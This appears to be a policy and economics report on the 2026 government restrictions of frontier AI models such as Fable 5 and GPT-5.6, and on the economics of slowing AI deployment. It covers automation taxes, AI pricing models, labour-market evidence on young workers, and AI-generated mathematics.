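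The public record from June shows little sign of this advantage. The information that led to Fable's shutdown came from Amazon rather than from an intelligence agency. Secret intelligence may also have played a part. A government often can't reveal such information without compromising the source, but when it withholds the information, the public has to trust a decision it can't check.

Another argument is that labs have the wrong incentives, so a regulator should cap the number of test users and then decide whether to approve the system, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. The GPT-5.6 preview came close to this arrangement. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator cares about society as a whole, while an actual government also has allies, rivals and its own needs as a customer. In spring 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70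 organisations, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

### Law, favouritism and consent

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and its power to stop exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners. Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in three published opinions that remote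 use of cloud software is not one. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but a court may never settle the question, because Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks.

Critics also suspected favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." A bank that gets a powerful model two weeks before its competitors gains a commercial advantage as well as better security. Smaller labs feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large companies that had taken part in discussions about the rules.

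Some observers also thought that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that Commerce could end this speculation by publishing its reasons. The government restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which makes pure hostility to Anthropic a less likely explanation. It did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request and negotiating, after sending Anthropic an order on a Friday afternoon. But Fable was already on sale when officials learned of the jailbreak, so they had less time to negotiate.

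David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said on a podcast that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that there was "some truth to it". Part of this fits Anthropic's own account. By the end of June, according to the company, it had been working with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, which dates the start to about 21 April. But Anthropic's warnings explain why officials were worried about such models in general, not why they acted on 12 June. Sacks was also a party to the dispute, since he reportedly helped persuade Trump in May to put off the stricter version of the order.

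Foreign defenders in particular lost out. The approval of 26 June covered a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners at the end of the month. Yet a flaw in widely used software endangers a Dutch hospital as much as an American one. It was also unclear in August whether allied governments could become trusted partners. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Any such exclusion had ended by December, when the institute reported that it had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

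The last objection is that companies can't really refuse to take part. OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, but agreed to it while its main rival's newest models were offline by government order. A company that declines a review can't know whether Commerce will send it a letter too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Altman's remark that the process for Astra's review was voluntary but "we of course did it" suggests something similar.

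OpenAI objected at the time that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied because it thought doing so was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. By September, Altman was calling the Astra review "productive" and expected cooperation with governments to matter more as models improved. These positions are compatible, because a lab can welcome government testing of a model while opposing government control over which customers get it first.

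### What the delays gained

The restrictions of June and July produced three periods in which some people had a model and others did not.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who had access | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | 14 | No customers had Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic and officials reviewed the Amazon report |
| 26 June to 1 July | 5 | Selected US organisations had Mythos 5, and the public had neither | Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic's new safeguards and commitments |
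| 26 June to 9 July | 13 | About 20 customers had GPT-5.6 at first | Further government tests and "many changes" |

In the first period, defenders lost time because they had to go back to other models. In the second, a few of them had access to Mythos 5 for five days while Fable was unavailable. That added little to their head start, because Fable's safeguards were in place before the shutdown.

Only the GPT-5.6 preview gave selected customers a clear lead over the public, and that lead was short. At the installation rate that Landolt and colleagues assume, even a patch that shipped on the first day of the preview would have reached only about a fifth of machines by 9 July. The preview also included only twenty customers, compared with roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing.

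The government gained the most, with time to test both companies' models and lasting promises from Anthropic. The public doesn't know whether agencies also used the time to strengthen their own systems. Fable's users gained a better classifier, but Anthropic could probably have built it while the model stayed on sale.

The decision on 12 June to shut Fable down is easier to defend than keeping it offline for 19 days. Officials who have just heard of a jailbreak may not know how serious it is, and switching a model off for a weekend does limited damage if the jailbreak proves minor. Once tests had shown that older models could do the same things, each further day offline was harder to justify. The shutdown was possible only because Fable was not an open-weight model.

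## The economics of slowing deployment for workers

The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lasted less than three weeks, long enough for testers to examine the safeguards. A bookkeeper who loses a job to AI usually needs much longer to find equally well-paid work. Adjustment friction is anything that makes this move slow or costly, such as retraining, months of searching, a house that is hard to sell, or skills that the next employer doesn't need.

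Earlier shocks suggest that this friction is large. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) draws on two sets of estimates for the United States. By 2007, workers who had held routine, easily automated jobs in 1985 had seen their wages fall 16% behind those of similar workers in other occupations. Between 1992 and 2007, workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports lost about half a year's pay in total compared with workers in other industries.

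### Why a slower shock does less harm

Suppose AI permanently lowers pay in some occupation by 30%, and that each year 4% of the workers still in it retire or move to jobs that pay as much as theirs used to. If the whole cut comes at once, the average worker loses 7.5 years' pay before leaving. If pay falls evenly over ten years to the same level, the average loss is about 6.2 years' pay, or 18% less. AI takes over the same work in both cases, but with the gradual cut, a third of the workers have left before it reaches its full size.

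A slow decline is also easier to live with. A family whose income falls by 3% a year can cut back on holidays and save for worse times, while a family that loses 30% overnight may miss its mortgage payments. Young people who see an occupation shrinking can train for something else.

But slowing AI down also delays cheaper goods and services for everyone who would have benefited from them. The economic models below compare the harm from this delay with the benefit to workers. Unlike the models of learning about risk, they assume that everyone already knows what the technology does.

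### Temporary taxes on automation

*Optimal Gradualism* models the economy as a set of islands, each standing for one kind of job. A new technology can do the work on some islands, at a cost that falls over time. Workers on those islands can't earn more than the technology costs, because firms would use the technology instead. Each year, a fixed share of them manage to move to other islands, where pay is rising because the economy has become more productive. Everyone is better off in the end, but the people who leave late go through years of low pay first.

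A tax on the technology makes it more expensive and so raises the pay of the workers who are still competing with it. For a single threatened occupation, and leaving out the effects on workers elsewhere, Lehr and Restrepo's formula for the best tax is

τ = (*W*/*K*) · (*v* − 1) · *e*.

*W* is the total pay of the workers still in the occupation, and *K* is what firms spend on the technology. *v* is the value of an extra dollar to those workers compared with its value to the average person, and *e* is the percentage by which their pay falls when firms use 1% more of the technology.

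Suppose the workers earn a total of $40 billion a year and firms spend the same amount on the technology. If an extra dollar is worth 30% more to these workers than to the average person, and *e* is 0.3, the best tax is 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If total pay halves over the following years and spending on the technology doubles, with nothing else changed, the best tax falls to about 2%, because it raises costs on a lot of technology to help few workers. Once everyone has left the occupation, the tax should be zero.

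Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to three episodes. They estimate that only 2.7% of the US workers affected by the automation of routine jobs moved to other work each year. The best tax on that automation would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. It would have turned the workers' loss of 1% to 3% in lifetime welfare into a gain of up to 1%. For Chinese imports, the best tax was 5% to 10% during the 1990s. Workers in the exposed industries would still have lost almost 9%, compared with at least 9.5% without the tax, so a tax of this size does little for people hit by a very large shock.

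The third episode is Colombia's 1990 trade reform, which cut effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years. In the model, the government should still have had a quarter of the original tariffs in place ten years after the reform began. Colombia's speed would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers could move each year, but an estimated 3% could.

The case for these taxes holds only during the transition. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) studies only the long run, after the economy has settled, and finds that the best robot tax is zero under its baseline assumptions.

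### A tax compared with a delay

Lehr and Restrepo reject the conclusion that labs should therefore release their models more slowly. They distinguish between taxing a technology and having a worse one. Suppose AI could do a million tasks, with savings spread evenly between $0 and $10 per task. A tax of $1 per task stops firms from using AI on the 100,000 tasks where it would save them less than $1. This loses $50,000 in savings, an average of 50 cents per task. On the other 900,000 tasks, firms pay $900,000 in tax, which the government can give back to the public.

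Now suppose there is no tax, but slower progress makes the AI cost $1 more per task to run. Firms give up the same 100,000 tasks, and workers get the same protection. But firms now spend the $900,000 on extra computing, and nobody gets it back. Lehr and Restrepo find that faster technological progress always raises welfare when the best taxes are in place. Even without taxes, they find no gain from slower progress in either the routine-job or the Chinese import case.

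Staging a release by audience is more like the slower progress than the tax. While a lab limits a model to fifty customers, every other firm goes without the savings, and the limit raises no revenue. Staging by price is closer to the tax because the lab collects the extra money customers pay. But that money goes to the lab's shareholders, while in *Optimal Gradualism* the government shares the tax revenue equally among all households.

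Direct payments to displaced workers would be better than either if a government could identify those workers, but in practice this is difficult. The United States has a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of income workers lost to trade.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

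The taxes in *Optimal Gradualism* reduce output somewhat to help the people who lose from automation. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that even a government that did not care about inequality should slow automation, because firms automate faster than is economically efficient.

The argument for slowing automation depends on displaced workers having trouble borrowing. A worker whose occupation has just been automated expects to earn more again after finding a new one. It would make sense to borrow against that future income, but banks rarely lend to people without a job. Such a worker might gladly give up $120 next year for $100 today. Firms, however, decide how much to automate using the market interest rate. If the rate is 5%, a firm will spend $100 on automation this year to earn $106 next year. The costs of automation come early and the gains arrive later, as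 workers settle into new jobs. The firm therefore spends money in the years when displaced workers need it most and earns it back when they need it less.

Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to US wages since 1980. In the model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years with the best tax. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% after a decade, and is close to zero by year 25.

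The press reported an earlier, stronger version of this result. In their working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) found that automation should take at least twice as long to get halfway and that slowing it would raise welfare by about 4%. Olson (2022) reported in a press article that the speed of automation "should be cut in half". In the published version, the best policy still slows automation, but only by about a quarter, and the welfare gain is 0.20%, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. Among other changes, the later model includes progressive income taxes, which already cushion displaced workers, and assumes that people are less bothered by uneven spending.

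The average also combines gains for some groups with losses for others. In the published version, workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Still, Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving automated workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run value of the US Congress's 2022 budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

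Both papers use data on robots, office software and imports, which spread over decades. Beraja and Zorzi report that the gains from intervening are larger if the pay gap between automated and other occupations opens faster than it did after 1980. If AI displaces workers within a few years, the case for slowing it would therefore be stronger than their main figures suggest.

### How a lab with social aims would set its price

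In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how an AI company that cares about society as well as profit should price its models. They note that both OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have deployed advanced models conservatively, partly to give the labour market time to adjust.

Their starting point is Lerner's rule, a standard result about a seller with no direct competitors. Such a seller makes the most profit when

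(*P* − *MC*)/*P* = 1/ε.

*P* is the price, *MC* is the marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If a unit of AI work costs $50 to supply and ε is 3, the most profitable price is $75. If customers are more sensitive to price and ε is 4, it is about $67.

In the model, customers become less sensitive to price over time. At first, the AI company competes with human workers who do the same job, so raising the price sends some customers back to them. As workers leave the occupation, the company faces less competition and can charge more. A company interested only in profit would therefore raise its markup over the years, which is the opposite of staging by price.

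For a company with social aims, the rule becomes

(*P* − *MC*)/*P* = *M*/ε,

where, in simplified notation,

*M* = 1 − μ + μ*G* + λ*D*.

Each part of *M* stands for one motive:

- The 1 is profit. If the company cares about nothing else, *M* = 1 and Lerner's rule returns.
- The −μ is efficiency. A company that values the public's gains charges less, so that more people can use the AI. If it cared about the public as much as about its own profit, μ would be 1, and with no other motives it would sell at cost.
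- *G* is distribution. It is positive when the AI competes mainly with people from poorer households, which is a reason to charge more, and negative when it competes with richer ones.
- *D* is disruption, and λ is how much the company wants to avoid it. *D* is larger when many workers remain in the occupation, when AI does little of the work so far, and when the workers' incomes are low, because the same loss in dollars is then a larger share of their pay.

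Lehr and Restrepo calculate prices for 525 US occupations, assuming an AI can do each job for half the cost of a worker. They set μ at 0.5, so the company will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the public. They set λ at 0.5, so it will give up $1 of profit to raise the average displaced worker's pay by $2.

In this model, the AI's work is indistinguishable from a person's, so workers' pay falls to the price of the AI. The last column of the table follows from that.

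| Who sets the price, and why | Markup over cost at the start | Markup in the long run | Starting pay of a worker who used to earn $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that wants only profit | 32% | 50% | $66 |
| Company that values profit and efficiency | 15% | 20% | $57.50 |
| Company with all the motives, AI replacing low-paid work | 33% | 20% | $66.50 |
| Company with all the motives, AI replacing high-paid work | 15% | 20% | $57.50 |
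| Government planner concerned with welfare and stability, low-paid work | 7% | 0% | $53.50 |

The distribution motive has hardly any effect on the markup, because low-paid workers often live in households that aren't poor. The average US cashier, for example, lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. Raising pay in the worst-paid jobs is therefore a weak way to help the poorest households, many of which have no earnings. For AI that replaces low-paid work, the wish to avoid disruption accounts for almost all of the rise in the markup from 15% to 33%.

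The 33% markup is nearly what a purely selfish monopolist would charge. Such a company keeps its price high to make money, and the high price happens to protect the workers it competes with.

### Why Lehr and Restrepo favour cheap access

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a powerful AI company usually benefits society most by charging less than its market power allows. If a company charges $66 for something that costs $50 to supply, it loses customers who would have paid $60, and each lost sale forgoes $10 of value. Research that recommends taxing automation usually assumes that the technology sells at close to its cost, in which case a small tax blocks only sales that were barely worth making. A further price increase does much more damage when a monopolist already charges about a third more than cost.

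The exception is the very short run, just after AI arrives, when almost all the exposed workers are still in their old jobs and a company that wants to avoid disruption has good reason to keep the price up. That reason weakens as workers leave those jobs and AI takes over more of the work. It is also weaker when taxes and benefits already protect people who lose income, and it does not apply to AI that creates something new, such as a protein that no person could have designed.

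Much of this depends on the monopoly assumption. If several identical companies compete, the formula divides the profit term, 1 − μ, by their number. With four companies and μ at 0.5, the term falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Prices move towards cost, AI is no longer scarce, and disruption becomes the main reason to depart from the market price. Customers can already choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, so the case for slowing down may be stronger than the paper's headline result suggests. But the formula assumes that all the competitors have the same social aims. If only one company had those aims and raised its price, its rivals would supply much of the work it no longer did.

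The model also treats occupations one at a time, so a displaced bookkeeper can move to a job that AI has not affected, at the old rate of pay. But a frontier AI model might affect bookkeepers, translators and programmers in the same year, and then the jobs they would move to could be shrinking too. One of the paper's more surprising results is that a company with a cheaper and more capable AI should worry less about disruption, because the benefits grow with the amount of AI work sold, while the harm to wages in any one occupation has a limit. This result is not very reassuring if the same AI also reduces the number of other jobs open to displaced workers.

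Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses. The paper's advice that AI companies give up profit goes against their interests, but its case against taxing a monopolist's AI favours them. Readers can check both conclusions against the published formulas.

### Seventeen years for half the workers

*The Price of Intelligence* assumes that 4% of the workers remaining in an exposed occupation leave it each year. The share still there after *t* years is e^(−0.04*t*), which falls to one half after ln 2/0.04, or about 17 years. After six months, 98% are still there, so a six-month delay gives about 2% of the workers time to leave.

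The table repeats the calculation for the rates in *Optimal Gradualism*.

| Case | Share leaving each year | Time until half have left | Share gone after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industries exposed to Chinese imports | 1.8% | 39 years | 0.9% |
| US routine jobs | 2.7% | 26 years | 1.3% |
| Colombia after its trade reform | 3% | 23 years | 1.5% |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | 4% | 17 years | 2% |
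| Rate that would justify Colombia's fast reform | 20% | 3.5 years | 9.5% |

The two US rates count only people who change jobs. In that model, retirement and new workers add another 2% a year, bringing the rates to 3.8% for the industries exposed to imports and 4.7% for routine jobs.

At 4% a year, about 3% of exposed workers would have moved during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, and 0.7% during the two months between Mythos Preview and the first public model of its class. In a six-month delay, 2% would move, which is 200,000 people if ten million workers are exposed. But the other 9.8 million would be in the same position when the delay ended, and every customer would have waited six months for the benefits.

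Even 2% may be an overestimate. In the model, workers start to leave when AI arrives and their pay falls. During a delay, pay hasn't fallen yet, so they have a reason to move early only if they know what is coming. If a lab keeps a finished AI system secret for six months, workers don't know to move. An announced delay is more useful, because people can also save money or choose a different course of study. Lehr and Restrepo make the same point about trade reforms, where a government can announce a tariff cut some years before making it.

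To help workers by slowing deployment, labs would have to slow it for much longer than any staged release has lasted so far. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the tax on automation peaks ten years after automation begins. A lab could imitate this by starting with a high price and lowering it over a decade or more, but it would need to keep its customers in the meantime.

### When one firm holds back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives another reason why automation may go too fast. In its model, employers such as retailers or banks buy AI, and automating too fast harms them as well as their workers. An employer that replaces staff with AI keeps all of the savings, but because workers are also customers, the loss of their spending is spread across every firm in the market.

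Suppose seven competing firms pay workers $100 for each job, and AI can do the same job for $30, saving $70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on these firms' products. Each job lost therefore costs the seven firms $35 in combined sales, but the firm that cut the job loses only $5 of that. Firms also automate their easier tasks first, so further automation gets harder.

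In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative example, each of seven firms maximizes its own profit by automating 65% of its jobs. If the firms could decide together, they would automate only 35%. The table shows the change in profit per original job, compared with no automation.

| What the firms do | Change in profit per job |
|---|---|
| All seven automate 35% | +$6.10 |
| All seven automate 65% | +$1.60 |
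| One firm stops at 35% | −$2.90 for that firm, +$3.10 for each of the others |

All seven firms would be better off if they all held back, and so would their workers, whose average income would be $75.50 instead of $54.50. But a firm that holds back alone ends up worse off than if AI had never been invented. It still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, it gives up savings that would have covered the loss, and most of the benefit of its restraint goes to those rivals.

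An agreement among some of the firms only partly solves the problem. If four of the seven acted together, they would automate 50% of their jobs, and each member would still gain by breaking the agreement. A monopolist does not have this problem, because it bears all of the lost sales itself. In Beraja and Zorzi's argument, by contrast, even a firm without competitors automates too fast.

Most of the popular remedies don't close the gap between 65% and 35%. A universal basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not firms automate, so it doesn't change how much they automate. A tax on profits doesn't either, since the level of automation that gives the highest profit before tax also gives the highest profit after it. Retraining narrows the gap by helping displaced workers earn and spend again. Only a tax on each automated job closes it completely. In this example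 the tax would be $30, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other six firms.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products, and no central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls. If displaced workers moved quickly into better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

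The model doesn't include AI labs, but it suggests that one lab holding back would slow automation only if no rival sold a comparable AI system. If a lab withheld its system or kept the price high, employers would still have the same reason to automate and would look for another supplier. A tax on automated jobs, by contrast, would apply whichever lab's system an employer used.

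## Labour-market evidence from successive AI releases

Economists have detailed models of how automation could move too fast for workers, but only about three and a half years of data on what generative AI has done to jobs. Three dates matter for each new capability: when a developer releases it, when employers start using it, and when it affects employment. A bank might buy a model on release, spend a year rebuilding its customer service around it, and then shrink the department by not replacing people who leave. Staging directly controls only the release date. If the developer released the model six months later, the other two dates would probably be later too, but by less than six months if the bank used the wait to prepare.

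### Chatbots, reasoning models and agents

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) date when each generation of AI since ChatGPT was released and when it came into wide use, and rate how much of each job it could do. The last of these generations is AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves.

| Stage | First release | Wide use at work | Average exposure score, out of 100 |
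|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | – | – | 12 |
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

To calculate the scores, Dominski and colleagues took 19,281 descriptions of work tasks from a US government database and had a language model split them into 99,157 smaller pieces. Preparing a tax return, for instance, includes entering the client's data and reviewing the result. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then rated every piece at each stage. A task's exposure score is

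*E* = [*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)] / 3.

*A* is the percentage of the task's time that AI could save, and *B* is the percentage of the task that AI could complete to a professional standard by itself. *C* is the percentage of the task in which people keep an advantage, for instance because it requires physical presence or legal authority. A task with *A* = 60, *B* = 30 and *C* = 40 would score (60 + 30 + (100 − 40))/3 = 50. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores. Between the first stage and the last, the score rose by 65 points for computer programmers and by 9 for dishwashers.

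Models produced these ratings in 2026, so the ratings may reflect hindsight. But more workers report using generative AI in occupations whose scores rose more (a correlation of 0.71), and two sets of ratings that predate the changes in employment give similar results.

Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, they found no clear change in total employment in occupations whose exposure rose more. But the number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for every 12 points of additional exposure (roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job). The same comparison for the years just before ChatGPT shows no such fall. Young workers without a degree account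 for most of the decline, while the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by about 4.5%.

Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed more of them. Customer service accounts for about a quarter of the estimated decline, while computing jobs, where exposure rose most, account for only 2%.

About two fifths of the estimate comes from employment among young workers holding up in fields such as nursing, where exposure to AI rose little. A health care boom could produce some of this pattern without any AI. However, the decline is at least as large when Dominski and colleagues compare occupations only with others in the same broad group.

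The effect appears to have grown with each stage. A second method, which compares each occupation with its own past, gives a decline of about 3.5% during the chatbot period and about 4.4% from January 2025, when reasoning models came into wide use. The 3.5% decline could be due to chance. Three-year comparisons show a decline of about 3% up to the end of 2025 and 8% up to early 2026, when agents spread. The timing is suggestive, but these two estimates each have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and two quarters of data are too few to separate the effect of agents from other changes in early 2026.

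### Payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), like Dominski and colleagues, found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses a very different source, records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11% after November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths rose by 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

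The survey estimate implies a gap of about the same size. The most exposed quarter of occupations gained about 32 more points than the least exposed quarter. At 8% for every 12 points, the most exposed quarter would have about 19% fewer workers under 30 than if it had kept pace with the least exposed. The two studies use different age groups and comparisons, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes it less likely that a quirk of the payroll data explains the gap.

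Employers again hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not clearly in the second. Base pay hardly changed in either.

These results weaken under some checks. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and controlling for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something else hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but it understates AI's effect if AI affects them because it is good at what people learn in school. Exposed occupations also grew unusually fast in 2020, so some of the later decline reversed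 that growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that this reversal accounts for about 13 points of the fall since mid-2020 and that the other 17 took the gap below its pre-pandemic level.

ADP's customers are not representative of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to small or new companies that the payroll sample doesn't cover.

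### Why other studies find nothing

The most detailed study with a null result, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including clerical work, customer support and software development. The study linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The results rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% two years after the release.

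The Danish result is compatible with the American ones. The Danish records end in December 2024, just before reasoning models came into wide use according to Dominski and colleagues' dates. The earnings result also describes employed people who used chatbots at work, while the American decline came mostly from reduced hiring.

Another Danish finding is harder to reconcile with the American studies. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots than at those that didn't. If AI caused the fall, one would expect it to be faster at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. AI may, however, reduce hiring at companies that don't use it, for instance because they buy the work from companies that do, or leave posts empty while they wait to see what AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation and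 wider market effects among the problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. Still, the Danish comparison is the best evidence against AI as the main cause of the fall before 2025.

Other null results depend on what the researcher counts. Dominski and colleagues cite work by Fairlie and Wu that found no rise in unemployment among recent US graduates up to summer 2026, and studies of official records in Finland and Norway that found little effect on young workers. The US survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so someone who never got a first job in customer service doesn't count as an unemployed customer service worker. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause of rising youth unemployment, because unemployment has risen among young people without degrees as well as graduates. This assumes that AI mainly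 threatens graduates, but Dominski and colleagues found the largest decline among young workers without a degree.

The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that remote work explains about two thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. When Dominski and colleagues controlled for how common remote work is in each occupation, their estimated decline shrank by a third to a half and became less certain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller.

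Others blame interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI started to fall that year, before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation, because the gap in the payroll data kept growing after rates had peaked and come down.

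Together, the studies make it likely that fewer young Americans are entering exposed jobs, especially clerical ones, and that by 2026 AI is part of the reason. They don't establish how large a part. The adjustment comes through hiring, which matters for staged deployment. People already in an exposed occupation leave it slowly, at perhaps 4% a year, but people who have not yet chosen an occupation can respond to a warning at once. An announced delay therefore helps a school leaver more than a 50-year-old clerk.

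### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The employment data end in June 2026 and mostly describe the effects of weaker models than those now on sale. The Remote Labor Index measures how fast the models have improved. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, scored about 21% in the same comparison.

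Suppose a client has 100 such projects, tries AI on each one first, and can tell a good result from a bad one. The client would still have needed freelancers for 97 or 98 of them in October 2025, and for 59 in November 2026. Trying AI first would hardly have been worth the trouble of checking the results at the earlier success rate, but could save a lot of money at the later one. Demand for freelancers may therefore change little for years and then fall quickly.

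The index measures capability rather than how many clients have switched, but it does show a weakness in staging by audience. If a lab limits a model to selected customers for three months and then sells it to everyone, freelancers still face the whole jump in ability on one day, just three months later. To spread the jump out, the lab would have to stage the release by strength or price instead.

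### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In mathematics, AI changed people's career expectations within months. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT (2026), surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

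Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

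The posting therefore can't explain the pessimism in the survey. Mathematicians already had reason to be pessimistic by then. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) that AI could solve major problems. They objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a stand-in for understanding it. The survey measures people's expectations, and nobody yet knows how many will leave or how many posts universities will cut.

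The October posting also shows that the usual idea of staging is incomplete. Restricting access to a model protects people whose work competes with its output only if the lab also holds back the output. OpenAI had not released the model, so by definition it was still at the first stage of deployment, but its results reached the whole field on one day. A doctoral student who had spent three years on one of the 372 problems gained nothing from outsiders being unable to use the model.

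Mathematicians have little time to adjust at this speed. A doctorate takes about five years, so many of those who finish in 2027 began before ChatGPT existed. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Learning to use the new tools is much quicker than changing careers, but it may not be enough if universities end up needing fewer mathematicians.

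### What people did with earlier warnings

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a public warning to workers, employers and governments. Many Danish employers responded with training and tools. By late 2024, 93% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied chatbots and gave training had used them at work, compared with about 40% of those whose employers did none of this. Chatbot users who moved to a new occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers, though people who manage such a move may have been doing well anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard found that these movers were too few to raise the average earnings of chatbot users.

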